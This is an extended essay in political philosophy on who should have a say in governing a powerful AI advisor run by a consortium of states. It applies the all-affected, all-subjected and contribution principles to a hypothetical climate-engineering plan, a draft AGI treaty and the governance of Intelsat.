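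Gray, in *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion*, proposes tracking power as well as its effects. Suppose the United States considers a law that would allow heavy pollution to drift into Canada, and then drops it. No Canadian has suffered, but the United States could pass the law whenever it liked. Gray calls this domination, meaning exposure to someone's arbitrary interference even if they never interfere. D therefore has a complaint even if the members vote the cooling plan down, and E has one because a body that helps it this year could harm it next year. Goodin's circle does not arise here, since the consortium has its power before anyone votes.

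Gray separates domination from usurpation, which means making a decision for people that was wholly or partly theirs to make. Gray's example is a benevolent technocrat who follows every rule and judges everybody's interests impeccably, but never lets them take part. A superhuman advisor could be very close to this technocrat. Even if it designed a climate plan that suited D better than anything D's own government could devise, D's people could object that nobody had asked them. Gray thinks protections short of an equal vote can sometimes remedy domination, but that usurpation calls for an equal say. D could complain of domination if the governing body acted only for its members, but would have a much better case for equal votes if that body claimed to manage the climate on behalf of humanity and expected D to cooperate.

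Gray criticises versions like Fung's because somebody has to judge, case by case, how large an effect earns which kind of inclusion. Gray's own test also requires case-by-case judgment, because it is based on how dependent people are, how unequal the relationship is and how much arbitrary power the stronger side has, and none of these has an obvious cut-off. The test's real advantage is that outsiders can use it before anyone has harmed them.

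### One electorate for each question, or one for everything

Fung concedes Whelan's point that every decision would need a new electorate. He thinks the idea is less strange than it sounds, because many people already vote in national elections and also take part in school councils, unions and local boards. Fung and Gray cite Dahl, who counted 1,467 political bodies in the New York metropolitan region and noted that the citizens of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government. These examples show that such arrangements are possible, but few Fridley residents can have kept up with all eleven layers.

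If the advisor received thousands of questions a day, the consortium could not assemble a new electorate for each one. People also could not tell whether a question affected them until the consortium described it to them, which would make secrets impossible to keep.

The results could also be odd. If only people with vital interests at stake may vote on the cooling plan, A, B, C and E have no vote, because each gains only slightly. D would decide alone and would presumably refuse. People who think D should be able to block the plan, because no country should get a slightly milder climate by damaging another's harvests, could defend that veto more directly by saying that D has a right not to be harmed.

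One permanent world electorate has the opposite problem. D would have 2.4 per cent of the voters, and if everyone followed their own interests the plan would win by forty to one. Fung objects that world government gives people a say in far more decisions but almost no real influence over them. Gould similarly objects that each person could contribute very little among billions, but also objects to constantly changing electorates, because they would undermine the equality that members of a lasting community enjoy.

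A few permanent electorates for different subjects would be more practical. Goodin points out that federal systems already divide authority this way, and suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. D could then vote on the consortium's climate questions but not on its prices. D would still have only one-sixth of the people in a climate electorate of A, B, C and D, so the consortium's members could outvote it. People would also disagree about which electorate should decide a question. A new fertiliser affects farming, trade and the climate, so whoever assigned it to one of those electorates would partly decide who voted.

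### Does being affected justify a vote at all?

Dahl had a friend in Latin America who half-seriously wanted a vote in American elections, and the example still troubles supporters of the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz says that American decisions may affect the friend more than those of his own government, but that this gives him no right to take part in American politics. At most, the American government may have a duty to take his interests into account. Goodin compares the modern reluctance to give foreigners a vote with the behaviour of middle-class Britons, who won the vote in 1832 and were then slow to extend it to others. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of the motives for excluding foreigners, but it doesn't show that the friend should have a vote.

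Lagerspetz's argument is less damaging to D than to the friend. He thinks citizens have equal votes because their government acts in all their names, even when a particular law has no practical effect on most of them. The consortium has no citizens, and it resembles the firms, universities and international organisations in which Lagerspetz accepts that being significantly affected does create a right to be heard. That could include a right to information, to appeal or to demand that the body reconsider. So one of the principle's sharper critics would still give D's people a hearing, though not an equal vote.

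Lagerspetz also argues that Goodin's version defeats its own purpose. Theorists wanted the principle to tell them where to draw boundaries, but Goodin's ideal world has none. Any workable electorate must have a boundary, so something else has to determine it. We also can't just choose the electorate closest to the ideal. If it is impractical for all humanity to decide, the next largest group shouldn't necessarily decide instead, because the same practical reasons may count against that group too. Lagerspetz rejects Arrhenius's comparison with utilitarians, because utilitarians have a single measure of how close they are to their ideal and supporters of the all-affected principle don't.

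This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the principle to rank every possible electorate. Adding 200 million people from D would include those with the most to lose, while adding 300 million from E would include more people, and the principle alone does not settle which is better. But the founders don't need a complete ranking to know that adding D is better than including only A, B and C, whether they judge by the number of people included or by how much those people could lose.

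Lagerspetz's next objection is to giving unaffected people a vote. If a decision affects a thousand people but a million unaffected people can also vote on it, the thousand are at the mercy of the million. Goodin replies that people without an interest at stake would vote randomly, about 500,000 each way, and leave the thousand to determine the result. Even then, the random votes would not cancel exactly. If a million people tossed coins, the typical gap between the two sides (the standard deviation) would be 1,000 votes. The million would overturn a unanimous decision by the thousand about 16 per cent of the time, and a 600–400 decision about 42 per cent of the time.

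Lagerspetz doubts the assumption because real people also base their votes on prejudice, mistaken ideas of their interests, and opinions about how others should live. He adds that if extra voters were harmless, a large country could annex a small one without reducing the small country's self-government, provided all its people kept the vote. D faces a worse danger than random voting, because E's 7 billion people have a small but real reason to support the plan. Including everyone would give D a vote but remove any realistic chance of winning. One possible remedy is to weight votes by stake.

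A more basic challenge is to explain why being affected should earn a vote at all. In *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021) consider and reject five possible reasons: protecting interests, self-government, welfare, equal relations and fairness. Bengtson sets out the argument from interests roughly as follows. If a decision affects my interests, I have the opportunity to protect them if and only if I am included in making it. I am entitled to that opportunity, so I am entitled to be included.

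The cooling plan casts doubt on the "if and only if". D might protect its harvests through a treaty without a vote, and it could have votes in a world electorate and still be unable to protect them.

Bengtson challenges the argument from self-government with a point from the philosopher Viehoff. When a matter moves from private choice to a collective vote, I lose a large share of control over my own life and gain a tiny share of control over many other people's. Voting can therefore leave me less self-governing than before. Appealing to the group's self-government instead doesn't explain my own right to vote, because the group can still govern itself if I am left out.

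These arguments make it hard to show that each affected individual must have a ballot. They would also count against voting rights inside states, and Bengtson thinks the all-subjected principle fails for the same reason. They are weaker against D's claim as a group. D loses hardly any control over its rains if one farmer is left out, but loses all of it if all 200 million people are. A group can also exercise control through a negotiator or a committee seat, without a ballot for every farmer.

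Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, argues that people who appeal to affectedness do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. Sometimes the decision itself is wrong. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, says that some options should be ruled out no matter who decides, and gives the example of temporary migrant workers. If they are entitled to certain rights, a state may not remove those rights even if the workers agree, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Similarly, if the cooling plan would cause famine in D, including D in the vote would not make the plan acceptable. The all-affected principle is more useful for choosing among morally permissible plans that divide burdens and benefits differently.

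### Whether such a system could work

Robert Nozick tried to show that the all-affected principle is absurd with an example about marriage. Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Fung avoids the problem by applying the principle to organisations and not to intimate choices. Gray answers that a woman who refuses a proposal does not dominate the man, who can still run his own life. Warren replies that the vote would override the woman's own self-determination, one of the interests the principle exists to protect.

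Nozick extended the story from individuals to states, and the consortium's members might likewise say that what they ask their own advisor is their own business. Warren rejects the comparison because the relevant moral units are people, not states. The members' argument would be reasonable if a doctor in B asked a private question about a patient, but it would be hard to defend if the question concerned the world's rainfall.

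Other critics accept the ideal but think it unworkable, because large electorates weaken the ties between voters and shrink each person's say, and a separate electorate for every effect would be unmanageable. Warren proposes considering only essential interests, using several overlapping bodies that each deal with one kind of problem, and relying on many forms of influence besides votes. Similar bodies already exist, including separate authorities for schools, public transport and irrigation. Vancouver Coastal Health, a regional health agency in Canada, sets up groups of patients with particular needs, such as complex diabetes, to help it refine its work. Across borders, United Nations agencies and treaty organisations handle single issues such as food security.

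This is good evidence that institutions can be built around a shared problem, but weaker evidence that they would treat D fairly. Warren concedes that consultations often favour well-organised groups and permanent lobbyists, and that people usually need rights at home before they can organise across borders. If D's government jailed its critics, the consortium might invite comments on the cooling plan and hear only from officials. The local bodies also operate under states that can tax, legislate and enforce court rulings, while the consortium has no such authority above it.

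### When only the advisor knows who is affected

All of these tests except Gray's require somebody to predict effects, and Gould warns that deciding who is affected gives people who already have power a chance to keep it. With most institutions, outsiders can at least hire their own experts. But if the advisor is far better than any human at predicting the monsoon, D's meteorologists may be unable to check its forecast or produce a rival one. The example seems to imply that the members could have almost complete control over the evidence for D's claim.

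The members would not need to lie. They could ask whether the plan would cause famine in D, receive an honest "no", and never learn that it would cut farmers' incomes by a third. They could also ask the right question and keep the answer to themselves. The secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 had a similar effect, because a bank that did not know which algorithms were weak could not show how badly the weaknesses affected it.

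Even a well-meaning governing body would struggle to consult affected people in time, because nobody knows whom an answer will affect until the advisor has worked it out. A request for a cheaper battery, for example, might produce a design that makes a mineral from D worthless. The body could have the advisor first list the people its answer could seriously affect, and withhold the answer until they had responded. Since the effects would depend on what the body then decided, the advisor would have to forecast the effects of each option separately, much as Goodin's "possibly affected" version of the principle requires.

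D would be in a stronger position if it could ask the advisor one question: how would each option affect us? This would give D evidence without a vote. The members would probably object that the forecast could reveal a secret, and sometimes they would be right. A competent chemist would learn a good deal about the new battery from a warning that a particular mineral was about to lose its value.

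## Work out who is subject to the advisor's rules

An advantage of the all-subjected principle is that the people of D would need only a copy of a rule to prove that it binds them, whereas proving that the cooling plan affects them takes a forecast that the consortium controls. The principle also seems to fit how most people already think about voting. It supports a vote for foreigners who live in a country and obey its laws, and it explains why people who have never set foot there don't get one. It may do little for D, though, because nobody orders D's farmers to do anything when the rains weaken.

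### Why people who must obey should help to make the rules

The usual argument for the principle starts from personal autonomy, which roughly means that people run their own lives. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) takes three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always damages the third condition and sometimes the first two. Even a slave whose master allows plenty of good options needs the master's permission to pursue them. States coerce people all the time, so they need a justification that is consistent with those people's autonomy.

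According to Abizadeh, liberal justification requires that the state could justify its rules to everyone under them, giving proper weight to each person's interests, while democratic justification requires those people to actually take part in making the rules, as free equals. An enlightened autocrat, like Gray's benevolent technocrat, could meet the liberal standard but not the democratic one.

### Three accounts of being subject

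The simplest account relies on legal duty. According to Goodin and Arrhenius, in Bowman's collection, a person is subject to a law if a court could hold them to it, however unlikely that is. A burglar whom the police will never catch is therefore still subject to the law against theft. Goodin and Arrhenius extend the definition to laws that give people powers, such as the rules for making a valid will, though they accept that a defender of the principle might leave these out.

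On a second account, based on coercion, people are subject to a law if the institutions that enforce it could use force or penalties against them for breaking it. The two accounts usually pick out the same people, but they can differ when a body issues binding rules it has no means of enforcing, or when an armed gang enforces its wishes without making any law.

Ludvig Beckman, in the same collection, thinks the gang shows that coercion is the wrong test. A highway robber coerces his victims but sets no general rule for them, while members of parliament have legal duties about procedure that nobody will punish them for neglecting. Beckman therefore looks for a system of norms that includes rules for making, changing and repealing its other rules. Some body must have authority to settle what the rules require, but the system doesn't need police. A state's legal system qualifies, and so do the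 rules of a housing association, a sports club or a company, and possibly those of a pirate crew.

Rules in this sense have to be enacted, so table manners don't qualify. Beckman imagines dinner guests with clashing manners who agree on a procedure for choosing common ones and appoint someone to interpret them. They can then sensibly ask whether the procedure is democratic. Similarly, if doctors everywhere simply fell into the habit of following the advisor, nobody would have made a rule, but the governing body would make one by issuing a protocol for hospitals and setting up a panel to interpret it.

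The consortium is not a state, but on Beckman's account it still makes law for its users and members. A critic could object that a state's law is special because it claims authority over every part of life and is almost impossible to escape. Beckman replies that we must know whether a body can be democratic before we ask how important its rules are. This reply is a little too quick, because someone could agree that a chess club can be democratic and still think its rules are too trivial to give anybody a right to vote on them. That objection matters less for the consortium, because its rules could determine who gets the best medical advice in the world.

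### Rules for some people and rules for everyone

Most rules apply only under certain conditions, and Goodin and Arrhenius show that the size of the electorate can depend on how we read those conditions. Suppose the governing body requires users to keep certain answers secret. There are two ways to read the rule:

- Narrow scope: for every person x, if x is a user, then x has a duty to keep the answers secret.
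- Wide scope: every person x has a duty to keep the answers secret if x is a user.

If U means "is a user", S means "keeps the answers secret" and O means "it is obligatory that", the narrow reading is ∀x(Ux → O(Sx)), which gives every user a duty to keep the answers secret. The wide reading is ∀x O(Ux → Sx), which gives everyone, including non-users, a duty to either not be a user or keep the answers secret.

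The two readings require the same behaviour. A farmer in E who has never used the advisor complies with the rule on either reading by doing nothing, but she has a duty only on the wide reading. The wide reading therefore makes all 8,200 million people subject to the secrecy rule, and the all-subjected principle would give them all a vote on it. That is as expansive as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, which supporters of the all-subjected principle wanted to avoid.

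They prefer the narrow reading. Abizadeh later narrowed the principle's scope for domestic laws, a move that *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* discusses. But the narrow reading can exclude too many people. Swedes who never drive would have no vote on Sweden's seat-belt law. If a law applied only to factories that discharge waste into a river, the factory owners could vote on it, but the people who drink the water could not. Goodin and Arrhenius call this kind of result a serious embarrassment for the principle.

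A mixed reading does better. It treats the jurisdiction as a narrow condition and everything else as a wide one, so that everyone in Sweden, and nobody outside it, is subject to the seat-belt law. Goodin and Arrhenius think this reading comes closest to how democracies work, but they point out that it assumes existing jurisdictions are the right ones, which the principle was supposed to help us decide. The consortium has no traditional jurisdiction. If its founders choose the territory of A, B and C, 1,000 million people can vote on the secrecy rule, including many who will never ask the advisor anything. If they choose the advisor's users, wherever they live, a hospital in D with a subscription has a claim and a farmer in A may have none.

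Some real laws have no territorial limit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists. Goodin infers that the principle would give the whole world a vote on it. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, accepts this result and denies that it counts against the principle. A state that claims to govern foreigners without letting them take part has departed from self-government, even if it has a good enough reason. It can also avoid the problem by not making such laws, but it can't avoid affecting foreigners as easily, since almost anything it does could make them better or worse off.

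Andrić's reply is reasonable for legislation, but it gives the consortium an easy way to exclude people. The members could make every rule apply only to themselves and then change D's weather without owing D a vote under this principle.

### Whether a closed border coerces the people outside it

Abizadeh argues that democrats who accept the all-subjected principle must already give foreigners a say in border control. In his view, democracy requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces by letting them take part in the decision, and border control coerces foreigners as well as citizens, with guards, dogs, electric fences, detention and deportation.

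Abizadeh's conclusion doesn't require every border to be open. A state could control its own border if institutions that included foreigners had given it that power. He also points out that having a border is different from controlling it alone. Ontario and Manitoba have a border, but Canada's federal institutions jointly determine who may cross it.

Defenders of state control usually reply that a people can't determine its own future unless it chooses its own members. Abizadeh answers that this takes for granted which people has the right to determine its future. If foreigners at the border also have a claim to take part, citizens can't defeat it just by pointing out that they are citizens.

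David Miller replied in 2010 that immigration controls normally prevent people from doing something rather than coerce them. Coercion forces people to do a particular thing. Prevention closes off one option and leaves them free to choose among the rest. Someone Canada turns away may still have a good range of options elsewhere, and autonomy requires an adequate range, not every option a person might want.

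Abizadeh can answer Miller with his third condition, independence, which people can lose even if they keep enough options. A guard who threatens to arrest someone imposes the state's will on that person, whatever other options the person has. Miller's distinction is still useful because it explains why a locked door seems less intrusive than an order. But it is hard to apply to refugees, for whom the closed option may be the only decent one.

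The consortium's login page would work like a border. Refusing to answer engineers from D doesn't order them to do anything, so Miller could call it prevention. The American access order of June 2026 was similar for most foreign users, since it commanded Anthropic and they lost access as a result. Abizadeh could reply that the consortium presumably backs its refusal with threats against anyone who breaks in. But people who lock their houses also rely on such threats, and few people think burglars should help write the law of burglary just because it threatens them. Miller's test seems to be the better guide here. D's complaint is weak while the advisor is one useful tool among many, but becomes much stronger if D's hospitals can no longer provide decent care without it.

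### Whether the advisor's answers bind anybody

An answer alone does not subject anyone to a rule. If the advisor warns A that its dams will fail in an earthquake, A remains free to ignore the warning. People become subject only when somebody attaches a duty or a penalty, and this could happen in several ways:

| | Legal duty | Coercion | System of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User terms | Users | Users, if losing access would hurt them badly | Users |
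| Treaty duties | Member states | Member states, if the charter has penalties | Member states |
| A national law that adopts the advisor's recommendations | That country's people | That country's people, by their own state | That country's people |
| A training limit for non-members | Nobody outside | Non-members, by some of the penalties | Non-members |
| The cooling plan | Nobody in D | D, only if coercion includes changing people's surroundings | Nobody in D |

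User terms are the simplest case. A hospital in D that agrees to keep answers secret has a contractual duty to do so, but that doesn't settle how much of a say it should have. Goodin and Arrhenius give the example of an Australian author whose contract with a British publisher comes under English law. It would be odd if signing the contract entitled the author to vote on every law in Britain. Similarly, the hospital has a plausible claim to vote on the user terms, but agreeing to them gives it no claim to vote on the cooling plan.

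The consortium might answer that users who dislike the terms can leave. González-Ricoy and Magaña, in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, test this kind of answer by imagining a citizen of the European Union who is rich enough to move to another member country at no cost. Her government takes away her vote because she can escape its laws. She seems justified in complaining, which suggests that people who can leave are still subject to the rules while they stay. They admit that the example is not conclusive, because moving is never completely free.

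Treaty duties bind A, B and C as states. Their citizens usually acquire duties only when a parliament or court gives the treaty effect at home. The members already have votes, so the harder case is a state that joins after the rules are in place. Under a doctrine in nuisance law that Goodin and Arrhenius mention, people who build a house beside an existing factory have a weaker complaint about its fumes than people whose house was there first. By the same reasoning, a new member could vote on future rules but couldn't complain that it had no part in the old ones. The comparison is less convincing if a state has to join to get modern medicine, since people can usually build a house somewhere else.

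A national law can turn the advisor's recommendations into duties even for people outside the consortium. Suppose D's parliament makes the consortium's building standards binding in D, including any future versions. If the governing body then tightens the standards, every builder in D has a new legal duty. On the legal-duty account, the people of D should have had a vote in the consortium.

In a similar example from Andrić, the Lazylanders admire Bureaucracia's traffic laws and, to save trouble, pass a law that makes them valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then considers a speed limit, which the Lazylanders oppose. The legal-duty version of the principle gives them a vote on it. Andrić thinks this is plainly wrong, because the Bureaucracians are governing themselves and have never tried to govern anybody else.

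Lazyland's own police enforce the law there, so the example doesn't yet seem to count against the coercion version. Andrić therefore adds an agreement under which Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's roads and fine its drivers. Bureaucracia now coerces the Lazylanders, but Andrić still thinks they should have no vote on Bureaucracia's speed limit, because they chose this arrangement and can cancel it.

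Andrić argues that restricting the principle to rules that bind people directly would not save it, since a judge's sentence binds people only because another law gives the judge the power to pass it, and a democracy must still be able to trace the sentence back to the people's authority. Andrić's later chapter in Bowman nevertheless defends the principle by appealing to the conceptual connection between democracy and self-government.

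Andrić's judgement seems right if D copied the standards for convenience and the consortium wrote them for its own buildings. D could also limit the risk by adopting only the versions that its parliament had read. But if the consortium wrote the standards for the whole world, or its banks refused to lend to countries that didn't adopt them, the consortium could no longer claim to be regulating only its own affairs. D's parliament would still have passed the law, but under pressure from a body in which D had no vote.

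### A rule aimed at states that never joined

The consortium might also want to stop other states from building a rival advisor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty with such a rule. The treaty would set up an international project to develop artificial general intelligence, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. This is a more ambitious system than an advisor that only answers questions. The author calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

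Under the draft, members need the project's approval to train an AI model with more than 10^27 computing operations. A non-member keeps its "good standing" only if it verifiably hasn't tried to do this without permission and hasn't attacked members, including by cyberattack. States in good standing get a share of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources, access to certain models and the right to trade in products developed by AI. They also get a commitment that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Other states get none of this and lose all AI-related trade. The project decides which states are in good standing and can change the computing limit.

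On the legal-duty account, the rule probably doesn't subject non-members to anything, because a treaty does not normally create duties for a state that hasn't agreed to it, and the draft only sets conditions for receiving benefits. But the requirement to ask permission suggests that the project thinks it has authority over outsiders. Goodin and Arrhenius call it presumptuous to claim to bind people over whom one has no authority, and "doubly presumptuous" to do it without giving them a vote.

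On Beckman's account, by contrast, non-members are subject to the training limit even if they have no legal duty to obey it. The project sets a standard for how they should behave, has a procedure for changing that standard, and decides who has broken it. A defender of the project could compare the limit to a restaurant's dress code, which doesn't apply to people who eat elsewhere, but the limit applies to what D does in its own data centres.

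Whether the rule is coercive depends on what a state would have if the project left it alone. The project penalises D if it takes away something D already has or has a right to, but only withholds a benefit if D was never entitled to it. Under the draft, the share of profits is a benefit because D did nothing to earn it, and so is access to the project's models, at least until D comes to depend on them. Cutting off trade is a penalty because D already buys and sells such goods, and it would be a severe one if most products came to involve AI.

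The commitment about sovereignty is closer to a threat than a benefit. D has a right not to have its sovereignty attacked, whether or not it trains large models. By making the commitment conditional, the members suggest that they might violate the sovereignty of a state that disobeys. Forethought may have meant only to reassure cooperative states, but an unconditional commitment would reassure them more.

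Under Robert Nozick's definition of coercion, which González-Ricoy and Magaña use, a threat must also be credible, and the person must comply at least partly because of it. The limit would therefore not have coerced a country that never wanted to train a large model. Abizadeh holds that a threat is enough to subject people to coercion. His version is more useful for deciding who should vote, because nobody can know before the vote which states will give in to the threat.

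Like criminal law, the limit may be justified even if it is coercive, since a rival AI could be dangerous to everyone. The all-subjected principle would simply give non-members a vote on the limit and on how the project judges their standing. The members could avoid giving them a vote by dropping the trade penalty and making the commitment about sovereignty unconditional, but the rule would then be a weaker deterrent.

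None of this would give D a vote on the cooling plan, which doesn't require D to do anything. The best argument that the plan coerces D comes from Abizadeh's description of coercive acts, which can include changing a person's physical environment to remove an option. Weaker rains do remove the option of growing certain crops. But the members are not trying to control what D's farmers do, and the lost harvests are a side effect. If side effects count as coercion, so does nearly all pollution, and the all-subjected principle becomes nearly the same as the all-affected principle.

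### Advice that costs too much to refuse

Governments might follow the advisor even if nobody ordered them to. Suppose it tells B's health ministry that closing small maternity wards would save 300 babies a year. The minister is free to keep the wards open, but newspapers will count the deaths the advisor predicted. After a few such cases, ministers might stop rejecting its advice.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone who knows what people should do has a right to tell them to do it. By this standard, the advisor is an expert and B's parliament is still the boss. A doctor who tells a patient that she will die without an operation isn't threatening her, because the doctor didn't cause the danger and can't remove it by keeping quiet. For the same reason, the advisor's forecast doesn't coerce B.

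The answer can change when somebody penalizes people for refusing the advice. A court in B might treat any departure from the advisor's recommendations as negligence, so that doctors who didn't follow them would risk being sued. The doctors would then be subject to B's law, and they have a vote in B. Or the governing body might stop answering ministries that had ignored its earlier answers, which would subject them to the consortium. González-Ricoy and Magaña describe a similar case, in which a company that is almost a supplier's only customer can use its market power to dictate what the supplier makes and how, though the supplier is not its employee. They think the coercion account might give such a supplier a claim to a say, but the legal-duty account would not. A hospital in D with no other source of equally good advice would be in much the same position.

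The governing body's power to cut the hospital off without giving a reason would be domination in Gray's sense, even if the body never used it. Republican philosophers, who understand freedom as non-domination, usually want people to be able to contest decisions, for example by demanding reasons and appealing to an independent body.

People may not be able to contest the judgement of an authority far more capable than they are. If D's doctors disputed a recommendation, the advisor could reply with an argument that none of them could fault. The advisor in this example is honest, but the doctors would have to take that on trust, and they might eventually stop arguing. A right of appeal would be of little use if everyone who appealed lost for reasons they couldn't understand.

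But people can raise many objections without knowing more than the advisor. Families near B's maternity wards can dispute the aim the ministry gave it. The ministry may have asked only how to save the most babies, while parents also care about avoiding a two-hour drive during labour. The families can also compare the advisor's earlier forecasts with what happened and, if they have access to it, ask it for the best case for keeping the wards open. The people with most to fear from the advisor's authority therefore need access to it, perhaps more than a vote on any particular recommendation.

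### What happens when the principle is applied to companies

Like the consortium, a company gives orders to some people and affects many more. González-Ricoy and Magaña ask who should govern a democratic company. The all-affected principle would give a say to customers, neighbours and even competitors, who lose business when the company cuts its prices. González-Ricoy and Magaña think letting competitors into the boardroom would wreck the competition that makes markets efficient.

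González-Ricoy and Magaña prefer the all-subjected principle, which favours the workers. At a badly run waste incinerator, workers and neighbours breathe the same fumes, and the neighbours may even suffer more. The company limits what the neighbours can do with their lives, but it can also tell the workers what to do, replacing their goals with its own for part of each day. González-Ricoy and Magaña think this is a difference in kind, which no measure of how badly people are affected can capture.

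Some outsiders qualify as well. Drivers for a company like Uber may be self-employed on paper and still work under the company's rules. González-Ricoy and Magaña would include such workers, and they cite an estimate that about one in three self-employed people in the European Union depend on a company in a similar way. For most other outsiders, they prefer environmental law, product-safety rules and competition law. Adding every affected group to the board would slow agreement and give managers so many goals that nobody could judge their performance.

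The same reasoning would give the employees of an AI company a stronger claim than its users to decide how it designs and oversees its models. Employees take the company's orders and know its work, while most users can switch to another product. The public could advise the company and control it indirectly, through laws passed by an elected government. But employees may care as much about profit as their managers do, so a company run by its workers would still need outside regulation.

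If the consortium followed this model, the engineers who operate the advisor would have votes but the 200 million people of D would not. That may be acceptable for an incinerator, because the neighbours' government can fine it or close it. D has no such power over the consortium. The case for excluding outsiders from a company's board depends on some other institution protecting them, and D would first have to find or build one.

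### Whether being subject is just one way of being affected

Goodin and Arrhenius, who treat subjection as one way of being affected, think the all-affected principle must at least supplement the all-subjected one. One of their arguments starts with tourists, who must obey local laws but, most people think, shouldn't vote on them. Defenders of the all-subjected principle can reply that tourists are not subject to enough of the country's laws, or not for long enough, but they then need a measure of what is enough. Counting laws won't work, since a parliament can put the same duties into one long statute or twenty short ones. It would be more sensible to measure how heavy the penalties are and how much the laws interfere with what people want to do. Goodin and Arrhenius argue that this amounts to measuring how much the laws affect people.

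Another reason is that governments make major decisions without ordering their citizens to do anything. A state may go to war or leave a treaty without passing any new law at first, yet citizens surely have as much reason to want a say in a war as in a parking regulation. The cooling plan is such a decision. On the strict version of the all-subjected principle, even the people of A, B and C might have no claim to vote on it until somebody taxed them to pay for it.

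A defender can answer that Goodin and Arrhenius have the explanation backwards. Subjection affects people because they have an interest in not taking orders from others. But González-Ricoy and Magaña suggest that they have this interest because there is already something objectionable about taking orders without a say. Suppose the consortium required everyone in D to register for a free account. This would take them a few minutes and might even benefit them, yet they could reasonably ask what right the consortium had to require it. A new battery that bankrupted D's largest industry would affect them far more but wouldn't raise that question.

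The defender could then use the two principles for different purposes. People whom the consortium commands would get a vote on its commands, and people whom it harms would have a claim to protection or compensation. This division fits the registration rule and the battery, but it is less satisfactory for the cooling plan, because D's people want to prevent the harm, and money might not replace a way of life that depends on the rains. They could demand a right to refuse the plan without demanding a vote on the consortium's other business. To justify that right, they would need to show that the members may not weaken the rains without D's consent, which the all-subjected principle can't establish.

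## Decide what paying for the advisor entitles members to

The consortium's members can tell D that they paid for the advisor and D didn't, which is a simpler answer than any argument about coercion. Under the contribution principle, their payments explain why A, B and C should govern the advisor and why A, which pays 60 per cent of the cost, should have the most votes.

### Why payers might deserve control

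The most natural argument is that the members bear the risk. If they spend $500 billion and the advisor turns out to be little better than a search engine, they lose the money and D loses nothing. It seems fair that people with so much to lose should choose the engineers and the budget.

The advisor may also never get built unless those who pay for it get control. A's parliament would hesitate to spend $300 billion on a machine that other countries could switch off. If A stays out, B and C probably can't afford to go ahead, and children in E never get their malaria vaccine. This argument holds even if A doesn't deserve its votes, as long as most people would be worse off if A refused to pay. D's farmers might not be worse off, since they would keep their rains.

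Payers also have a reason to watch costs. If non-members could vote on a budget that only members funded, they would have little reason to refuse a second data centre. But the same motive can lead payers to cut worthwhile spending. A proper study of how the cooling plan would affect D's farms would cost the members money and mostly protect other people, so a body that answers only to its funders might skip it.

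The argument from risk depends on who pays for losses. The White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a paper from the 1990s, examined this problem at Intelsat, a consortium that ran communications satellites. The owners would keep the profits if a risky new service succeeded, but if it failed they might cover the loss by charging more for basic telephone links, which many national phone companies could not get elsewhere. Hospitals that had come to depend on the advisor could be charged more in the same way, and would then share a risk that the members claimed as their own.

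### A return, access and a vote

Members who pay for the advisor might get a share of the profits, a right to use it, or a vote in the governing body. These rights often come separately. Someone who buys a company's bonds gets interest but no vote, and a train passenger gets a seat but no share of the railway.

Investors are normally paid for taking risks with a return, so the members' risk is a good reason to give them one. It is a weaker reason to give them exclusive access. If a hospital in D pays full price for its questions and the advisor has spare capacity, the hospital takes nothing from the members and adds to their income. Investors may want a vote to protect their return, but that is a much better reason for them to vote on budgets and prices than to decide what happens to D's weather.

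### How Intelsat tied votes to use

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on how much each member used the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent as new members joined. Its allies still had some power, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. On matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

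These were interim rules, and the United States had promised to renegotiate them. The permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973. Each member state named a "signatory", usually its national phone company, to put up the money. A signatory's investment share matched its share of all use, so one with 5 per cent of the traffic supplied about 5 per cent of the capital. It had roughly the same share of the votes on the board of governors, which made most of the operating decisions. Only public services such as telephone calls counted towards those votes. A signatory that also used the satellites for weather data had to invest more but got no extra votes for it.

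The treaty also limited how much power members gained by investing. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their votes. Five or more small signatories from the same region could claim a joint seat however little they had invested, but the treaty allowed only five such seats in total. In two other bodies, one for governments and one for signatories, each member had one vote.

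Intelsat charged investors and other users of its satellites the same rate for the same type of service. By 1994, 132 governments had joined, but Intelsat served more than 219 countries and territories, according to the White House paper. Intelsat gave its investors a return and most of the power while keeping access open to everyone else.

Tying votes to use was sensible for telephones, because the countries that made the most calls generally also paid the most and had the most to lose from a bad service. In the cooling case, A, B and C ask one question and D asks none, so votes based on use would give D no votes even though it loses its harvests.

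### What the arrangement achieved and what it cost

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its investors earned a return on capital of 15.9 per cent a year from 1973 to 1991, and many signatories made a further profit by reselling the service at home. The system also helped countries that could not have built their own. Johnson (1988), in *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment*, credits it with spreading advanced telecommunications, especially to developing nations. American dominance declined as other countries used the satellites more. By 1996 the US signatory held 19 per cent of the investment, still the largest share, according to GAO, the American government's audit office.

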